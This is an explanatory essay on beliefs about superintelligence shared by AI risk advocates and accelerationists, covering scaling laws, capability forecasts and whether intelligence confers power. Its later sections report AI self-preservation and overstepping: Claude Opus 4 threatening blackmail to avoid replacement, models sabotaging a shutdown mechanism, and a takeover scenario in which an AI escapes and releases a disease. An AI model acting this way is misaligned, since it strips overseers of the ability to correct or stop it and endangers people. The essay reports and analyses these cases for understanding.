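# Superintelligence premises shared by AI risk advocates and accelerationists

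## What are the two camps, and which beliefs are they said to share?

AI risk advocates and accelerationists are two loose groups that disagree about how fast people should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI risk advocates believe this technology could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that preventing this should be a priority. Critics call them "doomers". Accelerationists expect AI to transform the world and want it built as soon as possible. They call people who would slow it down "decels", short for decelerationists.

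The dispute became widely known in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Many journalists presented the episode as a fight between the two groups, and Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, described it as a debate between "two rival schools of thought". Other observers thought that both groups believed AI would surpass human intelligence with enormous consequences, and that they differed mainly over whether those consequences would be good. If these observers are right, evidence against the shared beliefs would weaken both groups' arguments.

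### Basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but the companies pursuing it do not agree on a more exact definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires AI to do better than people, but only at tasks someone would pay for.

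*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They describe AI that surpasses humans in "all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Anyone who includes military capacity in the definition assumes that higher intelligence brings greater power, which is a separate and contested claim.

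*Scaling* means improving AI with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping broadly the same methods. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building better AI. An *intelligence explosion* occurs if each generation of AI speeds up the arrival of the next.

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Programmers can switch off an ordinary program that malfunctions and repair it. But the writer Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that a very capable misaligned AI would resist being switched off and might drive humanity extinct to prevent it.

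*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who quote such figures often have different events and periods in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that 10% is a reasonable number for the chance of extinction within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential risk above 50%, without specifying a period. Bensinger and colleagues quote both remarks.

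### AI risk advocates

MIRI is at the strict end of this camp. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that the leading AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Yudkowsky has called for a ban on this research. But his colleagues at MIRI expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, which leaves open whether better methods could one day make it safe.

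Others in the camp want a pause so that alignment research can catch up with work on making AI more capable. Members of the camp also disagree about tactics. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described a split between MIRI and what he called incrementalists. Incrementalists think a moderate message keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI's leaders think the public has tired of hedged statements and might respond to a blunt one.

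Some AI risk advocates have a high p(doom) but still work for companies that build frontier models, usually in the hope of making the models safer. The political scientist Henry Farrell recounted in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023) that Anthropic began when employees left OpenAI because they feared it cared more about AI's opportunities than its dangers. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The same article reported that a departing employee had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

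Journalists often call the whole AI risk camp "effective altruists", after a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The label is too broad, because many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and take little interest in AGI. Those who worry about AGI tend to be longtermists, who consider improving the very long-run future a key moral priority.

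### Accelerationists

Accelerationism is older than the current AI boom. The philosopher Nick Land, who supplied much of its vocabulary, wrote of an inevitable "disintegration of the human species" once AI improves enough. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which Guillaume Verdon and others started online in 2022, is more optimistic in tone. Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", links faster AI development to the growth of civilization's energy use and gives an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability".

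The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the movement money and attention. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists Beff Jezos first among its patron saints. Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, so anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths it would have prevented.

Many people who want fast progress are neither followers of Land nor part of e/acc, including Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they answer critics who say their work will destroy the world, and they complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to reply to. AI boosters who simply want economic growth and better products are further still from Land and e/acc, and some of them deny that superintelligence is coming at all.

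The line between the camps can be blurry. Accelerationists cheered Altman's return to OpenAI, for example, even though he had argued that governments should regulate projects that aim at AGI, a policy most accelerationists oppose.

### The claim that the camps share their premises

The best-known version of the claim comes from the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who wrote in a December 2023 Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, that accelerationists and longtermists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet square, the two groups would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute",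 while noting that such disputes can be vicious.

Torres grants that the two camps have real disagreements. Longtermists think AGI may well kill everyone and want governments to step in, while accelerationists think the risk is negligible and trust competition between many AI systems to contain it. E/acc also aims to maximize energy use, whereas longtermists aim to maximize moral value, which Torres describes as roughly the total amount of pleasurable experience in the universe.

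The essay contrasts these differences with parallel passages from the two camps. Verdon wants to expand "the scope and scale of civilization", and the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill argues that a flourishing civilization is better if it is larger. Both warn that stagnation is dangerous. Verdon hopes to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use, and the longtermist Toby Ord proposes adding a level for a civilization that harnesses the whole universe. Verdon and Elon Musk, who has called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, both say that "the light of consciousness" must survive.

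Some AI risk advocates describe themselves in similar terms. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, said he was a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. When someone asked online for a name for people who favor accelerating everything except a few dangerous technologies, such as AI-enabled warfare, MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered "doomer". Yudkowsky himself once favored accelerating AI, and MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with that explicit aim. He has since changed his mind dramatically, but Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, still counts him among the people who gave the AI industry its intellectual foundations.

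Torres was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), and writes as its declared opponent. The quotations in the 2023 essay are good evidence about Verdon, Ord, MacAskill and a few other prominent writers, but weaker evidence about the engineers, investors and civil servants who make up most of either camp. The quotations deal mainly with what people should want from the future, and much less with whether AI will develop as both sides expect.

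The essay draws on a larger theory by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping schools of thought about enhancing humanity, settling space, expecting superhuman AI, reasoning better and doing the most good. In a paper presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

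Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree about little, but that their disagreement depends on shared assumptions. Both assume that human minds are not special or unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant listening to the two parties would first notice that both want voters to choose their leaders and the same laws to apply to everyone.

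Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the conversation's premises. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle other galaxies. Torres has if anything widened the label since. In a post that appears in Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, TESCREAL is just a name for the "dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". The broader the term becomes, the less it reveals about any one person's beliefs. Brennan's criticism therefore seems right, and it is safer to consider the beliefs one at a time.

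Farrell reached a conclusion similar to Torres's by looking at the history of the two camps' ideas. In a 2023 article for *The Economist*, he compared their dispute to a religious schism, with one sect worshipping progress and the other living in terror of godlike forces. He traced both to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades. Vinge expected that AI would then start "feeding on itself", and that the outcome might be delightful or awful. The futurist Ray Kurzweil took up the hopeful version and predicted a turning point in 2045, while Yudkowsky, whom Vinge influenced deeply, took up the fearful one. Farrell's main complaint was that the dispute had pushed practical questions about AI aside.

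The religious comparison has spread. Religion News Service reports that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say that some optimists deify AI and that extinction scenarios make it seem "godlike". Such comparisons explain why the two camps sound alike, but they cannot show that either is mistaken, because even a belief that someone got from a novel may be true. Vinge's deadline passed in 2023 without a superintelligence, which counts against his dates more than against his general expectation.

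### The "superintelligence perspective"

A more exact statement of the forecast appeared on November 22, 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gave the name "superintelligence perspective" to a set of three claims:

- **Imminent recursive self-improvement.** Within a few years AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress.
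- **Imminent superintelligence.** This process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- **Imminent transformation.** Electricity and the internet took decades to change daily life. Superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into ten years.

Williams notes that each claim combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. Someone may agree that AI will increasingly contribute to AI research and still doubt that the feedback will be explosive. Williams leans toward that position, which he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are advancing rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that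 self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than proponents expect. None of these arguments is decisive, so the sceptic must also allow that the full perspective may be true.

Williams attributes the perspective to people who work on AI and AI safety and to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. That description covers AI risk advocates and many staff at the leading companies, but it does not establish what accelerationists think. His examples of responsible scepticism include an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the three Mechanize authors. People can evidently work to speed up advanced AI while expecting it to arrive less abruptly than Yudkowsky does.

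### Four premises, and ways of holding them

The accounts of Torres, Brennan, Farrell and Williams overlap but are not identical. Four premises cover most of the beliefs they attribute to the two camps, and each premise has a strong form and weaker ones.

| Premise | Strong form | A weaker form |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling leads to AGI | More computation, data and parameters will produce AGI with broadly today's methods, and soon | Scaling helps, but AGI also needs new ideas or much more time |
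| Intelligence confers decisive power | A superintelligence, or whoever controls it, could overcome all opposition | Greater intelligence brings large advantages, which rivals and physical limits hold in check |
| AI could improve itself explosively | AI builds better AI, which does so again, faster each time | AI speeds up AI research, but bottlenecks keep the pace manageable |
| The long-run future depends on this century | Present choices about AI will settle the fate of civilization for as long as it could last | Present choices matter greatly, but later generations can still change course |

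A person may hold one of the four premises in its strong form, hold another in a weaker form and reject a third. On self-improvement, the people Williams describes hold the strong form, and Williams favors a weaker one. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, that scaling language models "won't be nearly enough", and that futurists have been recycling the idea of self-improving machines since the 1960s. If he is right about the dates, the idea is a generation older than the essay to which Farrell traces the schism.

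The first three premises are forecasts about what AI will do. The fourth combines a forecast with a judgment about what matters, and the two camps can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. Yudkowsky and Land both expect sufficiently advanced AI to end the human species if AI development continues on its present course. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop that development, while Land describes it as a process no one can stop. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky and Andreessen would both like humanity's descendants to spread through the galaxy, but they disagree about whether building AGI now would make that possible or kill humanity first.

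## Does scaling up today's methods lead to AGI, and how soon?

According to the scaling hypothesis, scaling improves AI in a fairly predictable way and will eventually produce AGI. Researchers have confirmed the predictable improvement many times since 2020. The claim that scaling will produce AGI is an extrapolation, and critics such as Torres attribute it to both AI risk advocates and accelerationists.

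### The Chinchilla formula

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and computation grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

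L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the model's loss on text outside its training data.
- **E** is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.69.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters, and the team estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34.
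- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from limited data. D is the number of training tokens, and the estimates were 410.7 for B and 0.28 for β.

The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is about 0.08, its data term about 0.16 and its total loss about 1.94. Halving the parameter term means doubling N^0.34, so N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, to roughly 540 billion parameters. The larger model's loss would be only about 2% lower, and the probability it typically gave to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.0%. Halving the parameter term again would take another 7.7 times as many parameters and lower the loss by half as much.

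The formula's main practical lesson was that developers should increase parameters and data together. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, after training on about four times as much text with the same computation.

In 2024 four researchers reconstructed the data behind the formula and found that the published constants fit that data poorly. They estimated α at about 0.35, close to the original figure, but β at about 0.37. With their β, halving the data term takes less than seven times as much text, compared with about twelve times under the original constants. Three of the four, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, went on to found Mechanize.

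The formula covers only pretraining, and laboratories have since found other things to scale. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Another is the computation a model uses to answer a question, which developers usually increase by having it write out long chains of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became more accurate as the company increased either reinforcement learning or the computation used to answer.

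Neither method removes the limits on scaling. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The recent growth in computation used for reinforcement learning also cannot last indefinitely, because a laboratory can increase its share tenfold from 1% but can at most double it from 50%. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

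These additions make the hypothesis harder to test. The leading laboratories no longer rely on the narrow version, in which pretraining alone will produce AGI. But if every new use of computation counts as scaling, hardly any result could refute the hypothesis.

### Why lower loss does not by itself imply AGI

There is a good argument that better prediction requires better thinking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked people to imagine a detective novel whose last page reveals the culprit's name. A model that can predict that name has in some sense solved the case.

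However, loss is an average over every token, and few tokens take as much reasoning to predict as the name of the culprit. A model can predict most of them from grammar, common phrases or facts that appear many times in the training data. It might become much better at reasoning while its loss barely falls, or cut its loss by learning trivia. The formula has no term for reasoning, and it gives no value of L at which a model becomes an AGI.

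In measurements from late 2026, OpenAI's figures for perplexity, another way of expressing loss, improved faster than their earlier trend, while two broad indices of model capability stayed on theirs. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a hypothesis on December 5 to explain the difference, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts each token better may still gain less from reasoning at length.

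Capability itself also has no agreed unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Loss has a precise scale, but no one knows how to convert it into a distance from AGI.

### Who relies on scaling

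Supporters of scaling most often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those that encoded what grandmasters know. The essay does not predict when AGI will arrive, and Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end because they learn by imitating people rather than from their own experience.

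Scaling plays a large part in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the AI risk advocates Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), based partly on extrapolated trends. In it, a fictional company builds data centers able to train a model with about a thousand times the computation of GPT-4. More computation takes the company only part of the way, and AI systems then do more and more of the research. The forecasting model that Kokotajlo and colleagues now use is based on "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. Assuming that algorithms will improve as computation grows is a weaker premise than assuming that today's methods suffice.

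E/acc's version is vaguer. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement on Verdon's newsletter, describes consciousness as "a simple phase transition achievable by more scale and more optimization/evolution". This claim is about consciousness rather than AGI, and it covers evolution as well as engineering. The notes treat greater intelligence as a natural result of growth, but they do not discuss language models or give a date.

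Verdon also has doubts about present hardware. His company, Extropic, designs chips that compute with the random thermal fluctuations that ordinary chips must suppress. In 2024 it argued that AI's demand for computation was growing exponentially just as ordinary transistors were approaching the size at which such fluctuations disrupt them. A year later its researchers estimated that their design could match a graphics processor on a simple image-generation task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Verdon stands to profit if people believe that existing chips are a bottleneck, and the task was far simpler than what frontier models do. Still, his view that scaling needs different machines is compatible with thinking that scaling works.

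Yudkowsky's argument depends least on the premise, because it would apply equally to a superintelligence that required some future discovery. In a 2021 essay he rejected attempts to date AGI by calculating how much computation it would need, partly because he expected researchers' methods to change. If scaling stalled, he would have more time to campaign for a ban, but he would still have reason to warn about superintelligence.

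### How fast models are improving

Much of the debate about how soon AGI might arrive now centers on a chart by METR. The organization gives AI models a set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

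When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. They then grew faster. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that prediction much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

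Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Williams, citing the update, puts the doubling time for horizons since 2024 at closer to three or four months. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold to sixteenfold each year.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra's figure of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Better data would be expensive because timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

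ErnestScribbler's reanalysis (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means some of the early growth on METR's chart was easier to achieve than it appeared.

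AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and when its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month. In 2026 AI also solved a previously unsolved Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

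Models do worse on tasks where the work can't be checked quickly. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly against extrapolating from METR's chart. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models handle real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons 111 and 114 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between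 June and October than either forecast implied. Some of the gap may come from how he converts scores on a general capability index into METR's hours, but a gap this large is still a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can take over.

AI is therefore improving very quickly at well-defined tasks and more slowly at work that depends on judgment. AGI, by definition, requires being good at both. The evidence supports the weaker form of the scaling premise well but does not yet establish the strong one.

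### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has repeatedly changed its forecast dates. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than previously forecast. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

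By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group still had little confidence in time horizons, its main measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would.

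The largest revision came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

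Their biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check much of it because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the forecast does not depend entirely on further acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, they still projected a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Since they were this surprised within three months, their forecast should probably have wide error bars in both directions.

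Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind. He had argued for a year and a half that language models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

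Progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and two years later they were settling famous conjectures. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a conjecture largely for the theory it inspires, but an AI company is happy with any change that makes training more efficient, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Persistent trial and error and ideas borrowed from neighboring fields could therefore achieve a great deal.

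Patel's argument has a gap, because a proof can be checked by itself, while a new training method may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it helps. He also has not adopted the strong form of the scaling premise. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Patel expects AI researchers, many of them machines, to find what is missing.

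Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

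Several differences help explain the two-decade gap. The institute's milestone covers every such occupation, so one lagging profession could delay it for years. The panels answered in April and May, before METR's report and the autumn's proofs, and superforecasters have underestimated AI before. On the other hand, the medians assume the milestone arrives this century, which makes them earlier than if they included the chance that it comes later or never. The November forecasts also come from people who follow AI closely and all reacted to the same news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several such revisions, including one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as well as many people who remain sceptical.

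### Whether timelines follow camp

Some accelerationists are enthusiastic about AI but doubt that AGI is near, as the founders of Mechanize did. In April 2025 Patel released an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu under a title that put AGI 30 years away. That same month they and Barnett launched Mechanize, which built simulated workplaces where AI models could practice computer tasks through reinforcement learning. The founders were therefore supplying one of the main inputs to further scaling. By August 2026 Google was proposing to pay $1.5 billion for Mechanize's technology and talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

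Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still had a fairly long timeline in 2026. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives 2040 as his median for full automation. Kokotajlo, his opponent in that debate, thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive before 2029 and wants companies to slow down substantially.

Short timelines are common among people building AI and those who want to stop them. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, decline to name a year in their book.

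A person's timeline is thus weak evidence of which camp they belong to, though it can affect what they want done now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, a position that is easier to hold for someone who expects AGI in 14 years than for someone who expects it in one.

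## Does greater intelligence bring decisive power?

The arrival date of AGI matters much more if intelligence easily brings power. AI risk advocates think a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Many accelerationists also expect greater intelligence to bring control of resources, but they imagine that intelligence spread among many competing systems.

### The argument from human dominance

In his 2007 essay "The Power of Intelligence", Yudkowsky argues that humans can make nuclear weapons because of their brains, though they lack the claws, armor and venom of other animals. He thinks people underrate intelligence because they associate it with book learning, although charm and cunning also come from the brain. He objects to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, because guns are a product of intelligence.

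The next premise is that machines can far exceed human ability. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, in which programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and practiced against itself. After three days of this, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

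A superintelligence would find strategies and technologies that people cannot foresee. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone can predict losing to a top chess program without predicting its moves. Similarly, an Aztec soldier watching Spanish ships arrive could not have worked out that the crew had guns. They offer one story of how humanity might lose, in which an AI escapes from its company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. But they expect a real superintelligence to do something nobody has thought of.

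Chess players begin with the same pieces, but a new superintelligence would begin without an army, a factory or a power station. A weaker player can win if the stronger one has a large enough handicap, so anyone who uses the chess comparison also has to explain why an AI would gather resources and how it could gather enough.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, addressed both questions in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because those are useful for almost anything. Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed five:

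- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they might switch it off, and it could make paperclips from the metal in their cities and the atoms in their bodies.

Bostrom says a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether one project gains such a lead depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI improves. In past races for strategic technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. A six-month lead hardly matters if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, but if the step takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. Bostrom thought a fast transition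 would probably produce a single winner and a slow one would leave several powerful projects.

The strong form of this premise thus depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. But even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to use the monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

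### Evidence on instrumental convergence

A simple count shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose an AI can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and three others if it stays on. If its goal is equally likely to favor any of the four, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes available to a running AI, the figure is 99 out of 100. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version, showing that in many environments the best policy for most possible goals is to keep options open.

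But developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, and an AI that keeps its options open need not try to seize the planet. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to examine the thesis. Even when agents' desires were chosen at random, Gallow found only some of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. The agents tended to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that gave them more choices later. They showed no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves, and Gallow concluded that the result supports Bostrom's fears only weakly.

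Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much. Arepo thinks that even on the most favorable reading, it poorly predicts how actual AI systems behave. Part of this criticism seems right. Writers often slide from "resources are useful for most goals", which is nearly a truism, to "a superintelligence will take all the resources it can", which is a bold forecast. The forecast requires an AI that pursues some large goal over a long time, since an AI that wants only to finish sorting a spreadsheet has little use for extra resources.

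In some experiments, models have resisted shutdown without anyone asking them to, as predicted. Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could continue their tasks. However, Anthropic had designed its scenario to leave the model few other options, and neither experiment tested whether a model would try to gather resources without limit.

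### One winner or many competitors

Accelerationists tend to describe the link between intelligence and resources as selection. Companies, countries or AI systems that use resources more cleverly gain more of them, and can put some of the gain toward becoming cleverer still. Their competitors must do the same or fall behind. Verdon grounds this process in thermodynamics. Land took his version partly from Omohundro, whose work Bostrom also used. In 2013 Land accepted Omohundro's list of intermediate goals and argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would outcompete one that served any other purpose.

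Risk advocates usually describe one system getting so far ahead that competition ends. Verdon and his allies expect competition to continue and keep people safe, because an AI that tried to seize control would face many others of similar ability. They therefore see a central authority over AI as a danger in itself, since it could create the monopoly that risk advocates fear.

Not every accelerationist relies on this balance. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Marc Andreessen described a contest between states that one side could win. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global AI dominance and the West does not.

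The many-systems version assumes that no system will pull far ahead, which is the point in dispute. Even if the systems hold each other in check, they may not protect anyone else. European powers balanced one another for centuries while conquering much of the world. Land accepts this possibility and expects competition to leave humanity behind.

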